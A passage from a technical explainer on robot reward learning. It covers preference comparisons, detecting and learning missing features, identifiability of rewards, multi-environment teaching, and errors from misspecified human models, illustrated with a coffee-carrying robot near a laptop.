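In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep ASQ's diagnosis but have the robot ask for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features but starts from a vague prior over the neglected ones, so choosing questions by information gain leads to pairs that differ in those features.

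The robot also tells the person which features to focus on and sets the coefficients of all the others to zero when it interprets the answer. In simulation, the vague prior outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than either alone.

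The zeros are correct only if people follow the instruction completely. Suppose the robot shows (0,1) and (1,0) and asks a person with weights B to think only about the laptop. If they comply, they choose (0,1) 73% of the time. If they keep weighing speed, they choose it 50% of the time, and the robot takes every choice of (1,0) as evidence that they don't mind the cup being near the laptop. A small coefficient for speed would be safer than zero, just as a small prior probability is safer than none.

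### When the feature is missing

If a robot lacks the feature that a person cares about, it may attribute their behaviour to a feature it has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

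The cup robot could make a similar mistake if speed were its only feature. Someone who slows down to keep the cup clear of the laptop demonstrates (0,1), and the robot concludes that they dislike speed. Every further demonstration makes it more confident of this. A prior over the weights doesn't help, because none of the candidate weights refer to the laptop.

### Noticing that something is missing

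If none of a robot's candidate rewards explains what a person does, the robot may be missing a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests for this. The robot keeps a joint belief about the rationality coefficient β and the reward weights, instead of fixing β. Every weight vector must have the same norm, because otherwise larger weights could make up for a smaller β. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight vector, the robot concludes that its features are insufficient.

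A low β also limits how much the demonstration can distort the robot's belief about the weights. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts the person's behaviour equally well, so the belief does not change.

In one example, the robot's features were efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. The robot inferred the right weights and a high β from a simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table. It also inferred the right weights from a real person's demonstration of the same preference, but with a somewhat lower β. When a simulated demonstration avoided the person's body, which no feature represented, the robot's belief favored the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over all the weights.

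People also correct robots by pushing them in the middle of a task, and the full calculation is too slow for that. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people want to avoid effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, the estimate is 3.5, and the person was plausibly trying to change those features. If a push of squared size 3 would have been enough, the estimate falls to 0.5. The person was probably trying to change something else, so the robot adjusts its weights less.

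The test can fail to detect a missing feature when the known features happen to explain the behaviour well. Suppose the cup robot has only a speed feature, and someone who cares about the laptop demonstrates two fast paths and two slow ones, all clear of the laptop. The speeds look random, so the best estimate of β is 0 and the robot correctly infers that a feature may be missing. If the person takes the slow path all four times, a dislike of speed explains all four paths, so the estimate of β is high and the robot doesn't detect the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the list of features grows, since a longer list offers more wrong explanations. More varied demonstrations help. A clumsy person can also cause a false alarm, because random mistakes lower β.

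*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies the same test to robots that help people steer towards a goal. When the robot has low confidence in every goal in its set, it learns a new one and adds it to the set.

### Teaching a feature with traces

When the robot detects that it lacks a feature, it can ask the person to teach it that feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a method for this, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the case where the person teaches every feature of the reward.

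The person gives feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to the laptop, they place the arm directly above the laptop and move it outward until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights. They don't have to give the feature a numerical value, although they can give a percentage if a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range.

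A neural network learns to assign a value to each state. It trains on pairs of states from the same trace, in which the earlier state should have the higher value, using the Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 31 states, the average length in some of the experiments, provides 465 such pairs, so even a few traces provide a lot of training data. But the order within each trace doesn't show how one trace compares with another, so a second part of the loss trains the network to treat the starting states of all the traces as equal, and likewise their final states. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the correction that revealed the feature was missing.

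On a real robot arm, someone familiar with the method taught simple features, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop, with only four traces each. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more traces. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features with ten traces each, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks and were not significantly worse than an expert's, although 12 people are too few to show that they were equally good.

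When the robot's list lacked one feature, learning that feature from traces led to a more accurate reward than training a neural network by maximum-entropy IRL. This held even when novices taught the feature in the simulator and the IRL method had expert demonstrations from the real arm, though an expert still provided the corrections that set the weights. The advantage disappeared when novices taught all the features, probably because the errors in the separate features added up. The evidence for using traces to add one missing feature is therefore stronger than the evidence that beginners can use them to build a whole reward.

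The method also needs more prior knowledge than it appears to. The network learned poorly from positions and rotations together, so the researchers gave it only the type of input each feature needed. The participants knew exactly which feature to teach. Someone who feels uncomfortable around a robot may not know where "comfort" is high or low, so they wouldn't know where to start a trace.

### Learning a feature from comparisons

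People who can't name the missing feature may still reveal it in their choices. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, add one learned feature to a list of hand-written ones:

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + w₃φ₃(x) + w₄φ₄(x) + w₅φₙₙ(x)

The first four features describe how a simulated car keeps its lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. The fifth, φₙₙ, is a small neural network. The algorithm first estimates the weights of the four hand-written features from the person's answers to ordinary comparisons. It then trains the network to make those answers more probable under the Bradley-Terry model, occasionally readjusting all the weights.

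Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, of which 70 trained the network and 30 helped select the best versions of it. On 75 new comparisons, the learned feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The hand-written features already predicted the remaining driver's choices better than anyone else's, which left little room for improvement. With only the hand-written features, the best trajectories were nearly identical for almost all the drivers. Adding the learned feature made the trajectories differ, as they should if people have different driving styles.

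The learned feature is hard to interpret, however. For one driver, it rewarded driving straight, staying on the road and keeping clear of the other car, which largely repeats the hand-written features in a more flexible form. It also favoured positions to the left of the other car. At first, the network's inputs included the distance between the cars but not which one was ahead. After Katz and colleagues added this information, the feature showed that the driver preferred to be in front. A learned feature can't represent anything its inputs leave out, so someone still has to make sure the robot's sensors detect the laptop.

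The choice of questions may also have hidden some preferences. The algorithm chose questions using only the hand-written features, so it did not search for pairs that differed in other ways.

### Asking which trajectories are similar

With either method, one person has to provide all the data for a feature. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to learn features that many people can share, by showing someone three trajectories and asking which two are most alike. One person may want a mug far from the laptop and another may want it close, to leave the rest of the table free. Both would notice the distance, so both could give the same answer about similarity.

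A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, which serve as its features. Let d be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person says that ξ₁ and ξ₂ are alike and ξ₃ is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₁, ξ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(ξ₂, ξ₁) − d(ξ₂, ξ₃) + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much further the third trajectory should be from the two similar ones than they are from each other. With α = 1, if the two similar trajectories are 4 apart and each is 2 from the third, the loss is 3 + 3 = 6. Training moves the similar pair together and pushes the third away. Once the similar pair is 1 apart and each is 5 from the third, the loss is 0. The robot then freezes the network and learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons.

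In simulation, features learned from 1,000 similarity questions were better than features learned from 1,000 preference comparisons, and rewards based on them predicted new preferences more accurately. With only 100 questions about a robot arm, the features were no better than those of an untrained network. Features learned from preference comparisons were often worse than untrained ones, because the network had learned patterns that applied only to the preferences in its training data.

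Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each, and the researchers trained one shared network on all their answers. The network's features predicted the true ones, table height and laptop distance, about twice as well as an untrained network's features did. They also helped the robot learn the preferences of a person whose answers were left out of the training, which supports sharing features across people. The gains were smaller than in simulation. Some people struggled when both features changed at once, since they had to decide which difference mattered more, and that decision may depend on what they want. The researchers had also described the two features in advance, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover a feature nobody has thought of.

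### Describing the missing feature in words

If the person knows what is wrong, saying so in a sentence is much quicker than answering a thousand similarity questions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduces FLEX, a method in which the person watches the robot and might say, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code to measure it. FLEX can also widen a feature, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

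In a simple navigation test, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the list lacked a feature, but only 0.59 when the list contained a feature that was too narrow. FLEX earned consistently higher rewards than the other editing methods across its tests. Removing features is still risky because the language model may remove one that the person cares about. With FLEX, the person can complain again, but only after seeing the robot make the mistake.

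In GRACE, a method by Sapora and colleagues, a language model writes the reward function as code, without needing a fixed list of features. A developer can read the code to check whether it includes the laptop, which is far easier than inspecting a neural network. But if the person forgot about the laptop while demonstrating, code that leaves it out may still explain their behaviour well.

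## What stays ambiguous even with unlimited answers

Suppose the cup robot has every feature it needs, and a person gives it unlimited demonstrations and answers. Some ambiguity can still remain, and how much depends on the kind of data and on the desk where the robot collects it.

### When two rewards are indistinguishable

Skalse and colleagues treat each source of data as a function f. For a person with reward function R, f(R) is everything that unlimited data from the source would reveal, such as the exact probability that the person takes each path. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable from that source if f(R₁) = f(R₂).

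Another function, g, maps a reward function R to what the robot later does with it. For example, g(R) could be the best path at a particular desk. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

For example, confusing weights of (2,1) with (1,2) does no harm at the roomy desk, because both favour the fast path (1,1), which stays clear of the laptop. It does harm at the cluttered desk, where the two sets of weights lead to opposite choices.

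### Moving a reward to an earlier step

Adding a potential, like the points for reaching the middle of the desk in the section on priors, changes a reward function in a way that is especially hard to detect. With discounting, the change is called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ(s) is the potential of state s. States where a run ends have a potential of 0.

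Suppose γ is 0.9, and the person gives the robot a reward of 0 for carrying the cup to the middle of the desk and 10 for then handing it to someone. The run's return, its total discounted reward, is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the middle of the desk has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for carrying becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for handing over becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The return is still 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.

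The robot could also end the run by putting the cup down, which originally has a reward of 0. Shaping changes that reward to −10, so the return of this run is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, as before. Every complete run keeps its return, so no number of comparisons between complete runs can distinguish the two reward functions. Demonstrations can't either, because handing over the cup still earns 10 more reward than putting it down.

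Comparing single steps can separate them if the robot picks the right steps. If it asks whether the carrying or the handover was better, someone with rewards (0,10) will almost always choose the handover, and someone with (9,0) will almost always choose the carrying. Comparing the handover with putting the cup down would not help, because both start in the middle of the desk and shaping lowers both rewards by 10.

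### What each source leaves open

When outcomes are random, the reward can change in another way that is hard to detect. Suppose a fast pass by the laptop spills the coffee 10% of the time. A reward of 2 for a clean pass and −8 for a spill averages 1. So does a reward of 0 for a clean pass and 10 for a spill. A demonstrator chooses before knowing the outcome, so only the average affects the choice. Demonstrations at this desk therefore can't distinguish a person who hates spills from one who enjoys them. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states.

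They work out which changes to the reward function leave each kind of data exactly the same. In the table, E is the average over next states, and a fragment is any part of a trajectory.

| Unlimited data | Reward functions R′ that fit as well as R | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | For some Ψ, E[R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for the best actions under R | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
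| Boltzmann demonstrations | E[R′] = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal at all starting states | Potential shaping only |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | R′ = R | No change |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least R′ = cR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with c > 0 and Φ equal at all starting states | Potential shaping, a change of scale and sometimes more |
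| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least R′ = cR, and at most R′ = m(R), where m is increasing and m(0) = 0 | A change of scale and, in some tasks, any change that keeps zero and the order of single-step rewards |

The noisy rows assume the Boltzmann choice rule with a known rationality coefficient β. None of the sources can determine the rewards of steps that can never happen, and complete runs also can't determine the rewards of steps that no run can reach.

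The row for optimal demonstrations assumes that the person eventually shows every best action. Under this assumption, the robot can tell A (speed only) from C (laptop distance only) even at the roomy desk, because a person with weights A will sometimes take the fast path close to the laptop. Without this assumption, even the all-zero reward fits the demonstrations.

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely because the robot can compare one step with a fragment of length zero, whose return is 0. That would be a strange question to ask a person, and real systems often show two clips of the same length. Adding a constant to every step's reward then changes both totals equally, so it doesn't affect the answers. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

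People may also judge a clip by something other than its total reward, such as its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a finding that a regret-based model has better identifiability. But such a model wouldn't separate (0,10) from (9,0), because carrying the cup and handing it over are the best available steps under both, so neither clip falls short.

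### Why imperfect answers can reveal more

Noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how large a difference in reward is. For example, weights of (3,1) and (3,2) both put the four paths in the order (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0), so a person who never makes mistakes would answer every comparison the same way with either set of weights.

Now suppose the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. They prefer (0,1) to (0,0) 73% of the time if their weights are (3,1), and 88% of the time if their weights are (3,2). If p is the probability of choosing the first path, the robot can calculate the difference in reward:

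R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p))

With the natural logarithm, this gives 1 for the first set of weights and 2 for the second.

The size of the difference matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot can take the slow path clear of the laptop, (0,1), or attempt a fast path close to it. The attempt works half the time, giving (1,0), and otherwise the robot has to slow down, giving (0,0). The attempt has an average reward of 1.5 under both sets of weights. The slow, clear path earns 1 under (3,1) and 2 under (3,2), so the best choice depends on which weights are right, and even perfect answers about the four paths can't determine that.

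The robot could instead ask a perfectly reliable person about the gamble itself. Someone with weights (3,1) is indifferent between the gamble and the slow, clear path when the fast attempt works one third of the time, while someone with weights (3,2) is indifferent when it works two thirds of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward for every reachable step, up to potential shaping and a change of scale.

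The advantage of noisy answers depends on knowing the form of the noise. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the difference between the options, the robot can't learn the size of that difference from their mistakes. The robot also needs exact percentages, so it has to ask the same question many times, but a real person would remember their previous answer. Not knowing β matters less, because the robot can still learn the ratio of the weights, which is enough to separate (3,1) from (3,2).

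The questions must also connect the paths. According to *ResponseRank*, the Bradley-Terry model determines the scores of a fixed list of items, up to a constant, only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. Perfect answers never meet this condition, because the best item never loses.

With a linear reward, the robot can generalise from fewer comparisons. If it learns the exact reward differences between (1,0) and (0,0) and between (0,1) and (0,0), it knows both weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for linear rewards in general, but adds that people usually don't know whether the reward is linear or which comparisons would be enough. Even with a linear reward, the robot would learn nothing about the weight on speed if every comparison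 were between two fast paths or two slow ones.

### Combining sources with different gaps

Two sources are incomparable if each separates some pair of reward functions that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either one alone. For example, suppose the person never makes mistakes, and the robot considers three sets of weights:

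| Weights | Answer when comparing (0,1) with (0,0) | Demonstration when choosing between the gamble and (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | (0,1) | Gamble |
| (3,2) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (3,−1) | (0,0) | Gamble |

No comparison of two paths can tell the first two rows apart, and the demonstration can't tell the first row from the last. Together, the comparison and the demonstration can tell all three rows apart.

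The theorem is useful only when the sources leave different ambiguities, and Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ones in a fixed environment. For instance, unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories can distinguish every pair of reward functions that Boltzmann demonstrations can, so adding demonstrations would remove no further ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues suggest that collecting data in several environments is a more promising way to reduce the remaining ambiguity.

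### Using the reward in a new environment

A reward function can work perfectly where the robot learned it and fail elsewhere. Suppose the robot moves to a shakier desk, where a fast pass spills the coffee half the time. The average reward of a fast pass falls from 1 to −3 for someone who hates spills and rises from 1 to 5 for someone who enjoys them. Demonstrations at the old desk alone can't show which reward function the robot should use.

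In a much more general result, Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment changes an action's outcome probabilities, a reward function that fits the old data can give that action any average reward there. This holds for any data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including all the standard kinds of demonstration.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the problem affects every true reward function. It can arise even when the two environments are almost identical. A reward of −110 for a clean pass and 1,000 for a spill also averages 1 when spills happen 10% of the time. If the rate rises to 11%, that average rises to 12.1, while the average under the original rewards falls to 0.9. The demonstrations don't rule out such preferences, though few people have them.

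Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor, using potential shaping. Suppose the robot can also finish in one step with a reward of 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two-step handover has a return of 9 under both (0,10) and (9,0), so it is the better choice in either case. With a discount factor of 0.5, its return is 5 under (0,10) and 9 under (9,0), so the robot should finish in one step only under (0,10).

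These theorems rule out a guarantee of transfer, but they don't show that it usually fails. The robot can avoid the problem with spills by showing the person a clean pass and a spill and asking which is better. S′-redistribution also disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

Another solution is to collect demonstrations under several sets of dynamics, the rules that determine what each action leads to. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies experts who share one reward function but act under different dynamics. It aims to learn a reward whose best behaviour stays close to optimal for the true reward across a set of dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a way to choose which dynamics to collect demonstrations under. The learner first cycles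 through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then picks those that should reduce its uncertainty most. The number of demonstrations it needs grows at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics are available.

### Five queries, or as many as the robot likes

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They assume a linear reward and a person who never makes mistakes. Each piece of feedback then gives one or more inequalities:

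w · (Φ(preferred trajectory) − Φ(other trajectory)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and Φ is a trajectory's discounted feature totals, not a potential. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the feasible reward set, counting only weights inside a ball of radius 1.

Suppose the true weights at the roomy desk are (2,1). A single comparison leaves half of the possible weights. A demonstration of (1,1) shows that this path is at least as good as the other three, so neither weight can be negative. That leaves a quarter of the possible weights. More demonstrations at this desk don't help, because a perfect demonstrator always shows the same path. Comparing every pair of paths also shows that speed matters at least as much as laptop distance, which leaves an eighth.

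Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with two features. With five random queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration compares the chosen action with the alternatives in every state it visits, whereas a query of any other kind gives only one inequality. With unlimited queries, however, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

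They also varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples for each number. Demonstrations had the smallest average volume throughout, although comparisons came close at 15 or more queries. The queries were random, so a robot that chose its comparisons carefully might have caught up with fewer.

A demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting state, and unlimited comparisons could establish each of those inequalities. Comparisons can also rank two poor trajectories, which optimal demonstrations never do. To prove that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward functions than demonstrations do, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one such ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations. They make similar assumptions for corrections and emergency stops.

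### When one environment is never enough

Suppose the laptop is so far away that every path at a desk stays equally clear of it. The difference in laptop distance between any two paths is then 0, so the weight on that feature disappears from every inequality. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment offers a kind of feature difference that the first one doesn't, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not from the second.

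Some environments are much more informative than others. In one pair of grid worlds, teaching in the first layout was enough for both, but teaching only in the second left extra ambiguity. Across 200 random layouts, the feasible set ranged from a thin wedge to a large region.

Larian and colleagues therefore developed a method called HSCOT, which chooses environments before it chooses feedback:

1. List every inequality that feedback in any of the training environments could provide.
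2. Repeatedly add the environment that covers the most missing inequalities, until the chosen environments cover them all.
3. Within those environments, choose pieces of feedback in the same way.

They tried HSCOT on 50 simple grid worlds and 50 with lava, holding out ten of each for testing. The baseline chose the same amount of feedback at random. Over ten runs, HSCOT's regret was zero in the simple test worlds with any kind of feedback, while the baseline's was substantial. In the lava worlds, HSCOT's regret was close to zero, though the paper's map of all 50 lava worlds shows an average regret of 0.188 for emergency stops.

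HSCOT used only slightly fewer environments than random teaching. With comparisons, it averaged 6.3 environments in the simple worlds and 7.5 in the lava worlds, while random teaching averaged 7.2 and 7.9. Most of HSCOT's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing better environments and feedback rather than from using fewer environments.

These are strong results, but only for teaching under ideal conditions. Unlike a robot asking questions, HSCOT's teacher already knows the true reward and how every training environment works. The feedback was simulated and error-free, and actions in the test worlds always had predictable results.

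### Why the two theories seem to disagree

Larian and colleagues conclude that unlimited comparisons are more informative than unlimited demonstrations, even when answers are noiseless. Skalse and colleagues warn that noiseless comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy, while optimal demonstrations are. Larian and colleagues don't discuss this warning, so this section's explanation of the difference is inferred from the two papers' assumptions.

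The difference comes from random outcomes. When every action has a predictable result, choosing a policy from a given starting state amounts to choosing a trajectory, so the ranking of trajectories determines the best policy and the argument by Larian and colleagues works. When outcomes are random, a demonstrator who chooses a policy is choosing between gambles over trajectories.

The attempt at a fast path shows how the argument fails. If the person demonstrates the attempt, the robot learns that 0.5w₁ ≥ w₂, which rules out weights of (3,2). Noiseless comparisons of the four paths show only that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0, which still allows (3,2), so no comparison between two of the paths can provide the demonstration's inequality.

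| Answers and demonstrations | Predictable outcomes | Random outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Comparisons settle at least as much | Each can settle something the other can't |
| Boltzmann, with β known | Comparisons settle at least as much | Comparisons settle at least as much |

The papers also measure different things, and a smaller feasible set doesn't always mean better behaviour. For example, at the roomy desk, comparisons halve the feasible set left by demonstrations, but every weight vector in the larger set already has (1,1) as a best path.

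### What feature answers and priors add

Neither paper analyses feature questions, but the framework of Skalse and colleagues can be extended to them. The following is an inference based on the model of Basu and colleagues, in which people tend to name the feature that most affects their preference.

Suppose a desk has only two paths, (1,1) and (0,0), the pair used earlier to show the value of asking for a reason. Comparisons and demonstrations then depend only on the sum of the weights, so A, B (both features) and C stay tied no matter how many are collected. Unlimited feature answers would separate all three, because those answers depend on the difference between the sizes of the weights.

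Feature answers also leave some weights ambiguous. A person with weights of (2,0) would name speed as often as a person with weights of (3,1), because the difference between the weights is the same. Comparisons can separate these two cases because the sums differ. Neither source can therefore replace the other in the desk example, and combining them reduces the ambiguity. If neither weight is negative, the sum and the difference together determine both weights.

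A direct question, such as "Do you mind if I carry coffee near laptops?", could work without any trajectories, provided people can describe their own preferences accurately. This doesn't contradict the theorem that one environment may never be enough, because the theorem covers only feedback that amounts to a preference between trajectories. A feature question about two trajectories still fails if the feature is the same in both.

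Priors only help the robot choose between reward functions that fit equally well. For example, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that can change over time. It shows that when a person's behaviour follows the maximum-entropy model, any choice of long-run values for the states gives a reward function that fits that behaviour. One of the paper's algorithms picks the reward function that changes least often. It works backwards from the end of the task and keeps the same reward for as long as it fits the behaviour. Another looks for a reward that uses as few features as possible.

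A preference for simple rewards would also choose (0,10) over (9,0) in the handover example, because the original reward only needs a non-zero value for handing over the cup, while the shaped version needs one for carrying it and another for putting it down. Choosing the original is sensible if the person only cares about getting their coffee. But someone who had the shaped reward would give the same demonstrations and comparisons of complete runs, so the robot would never discover its mistake from them.

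A prior can restore a guarantee if it rules out enough reward functions completely. Skalse and Abate give the example of allowing only rewards for a single transition, so no two candidates differ by potential shaping. The guarantee requires that the true reward is permitted and that the learner returns only permitted rewards. If there is a 95% chance that the true reward is permitted, and the data would then identify it, the learner will be right at least 95% of the time. If no permitted reward fits the data, the learner can detect that the restriction was wrong.

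## Errors from a wrong model of the person or from correlated features

Even unlimited answers help only if the robot interprets them correctly. If its model of the person is wrong, each new answer can push it further towards the wrong reward while making it more confident, which looks just like successful learning. The same can happen with a perfect model if two features always change together.

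### Trusting answers too much

Designers often leave the rationality coefficient β at 1 or choose it by rule of thumb. Suppose the person cares only about speed (A) and answers with a true β of 1. After one demonstration of (1,1), they mistakenly choose the slow path clear of the laptop, (0,1), over the fast path close to it, (1,0). They would make this mistake 12% of the time. If the robot assumes a β of 1, its probability for A falls to 0.074, as in the earlier comparison. If it assumes a β of 5, under which such a mistake would occur only once in 22,000 answers, its probability for A falls to 0.00003. At the cluttered desk, the robot takes the slow path in both cases, with an actual regret of 2. But its estimate of the expected regret is 0.15 with a β of 1 and only 0.00006 with a β of 5.

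More answers to the same question don't solve the problem. A person with weights A would typically choose (1,0) about nine times in ten, which leads to these beliefs:

| Assumed β | A (speed) | B (both) | C (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.746 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.963 | 0.000 |

With a β of 5, someone with weights A would almost never make even one mistake. Someone with weights B has no preference between the two paths, so B can explain any mixture of answers. As the answers accumulate, the robot becomes certain of B. It still takes the fast path at the cluttered desk, but it treats this person as almost indifferent to a choice that matters a lot to them.

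The problem arises partly because the three candidates fix the size of the weights, so the robot can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this trade-off between β and the reward's scale. Rescaling also helps less when the robot combines several kinds of feedback and has misjudged β by a different factor for each, because no single scale corrects all the errors.

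Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated the rationality level β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Simulated people first gave feedback based on four known rewards, and the robot chose the β that made this feedback most probable. It then used that β to learn an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated β led to much lower regret than a default β of 1 and worked about as well as the true β.

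They also found that it is safer to guess β too low than too high. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward fits the data at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. But if the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the table, the robot learns more slowly with a β of 0.2 but still favours the right candidate.

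Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, although a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

The value of β also affects which questions are worth asking. When people were equally unreliable at comparing and demonstrating, comparisons gave more information, because a careless demonstrator can choose from many uninformative trajectories. The usual advice to start with demonstrations therefore depends on how well people can demonstrate.

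Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, and helped even more when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is small, and the method assumes that people pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own.

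*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This method doesn't need a preset formula for human decisions, though the model may still fail on people who behave unlike those in its training data.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

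The cup robot could make the same mistake if the arm's fast mode is locked during demonstrations. A person with weights A can then show only the two slow paths, and has no reason to prefer either. Suppose they show (0,1) twice and (0,0) twice. If the robot accounts for the lock, it gives A a probability of 0.557 and C (distance only) 0.098. If it assumes that all four paths were available, these probabilities become 0.014 and 0.762. Under that wrong assumption, more demonstrations with the fast mode locked would raise the probability of C further.

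Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this error in four simulated grid worlds. They compared a robot that assumed the wrong set of options with one that knew the right set. The median regret was zero for every version, so the error often made no difference to behaviour. The averages varied much more:

| The robot's assumed options | Best option available to the person? | Average regret |
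|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

A negative value means the robot did better with the wrong set than with the right one. In the last row, the largest regret was 24.7. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

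Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a large set of options may limit the harm. This makes the case in the last row less likely, but in the peanut example the robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had more options than they did. It would be safer to ask people what they could have done. Comparisons also help because the robot chooses both options, although people may still overlook something in a recording.

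### Judging the decision instead of the total reward

The Bradley-Terry model usually assumes that people compare the total reward in two clips. Suppose the cup robot loses 1 point for every step until it delivers the coffee. In one clip it moves two steps towards the person, and in another it moves two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people will choose at random, though most would surely prefer the first.

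Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, in the sense of its shortfall from the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret of a clip = V\*(start) − [reward during the clip + V\*(end)]

V\* is the total reward the robot would collect from a state onward if it acted optimally. If both clips start five steps from the person, V\*(start) is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Replacing total reward with negative regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a β of 1, gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first clip.

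When outcomes are random, their full model evaluates the decision regardless of luck. Recklessly carrying coffee past the laptop counts as a bad choice even if the coffee doesn't spill.

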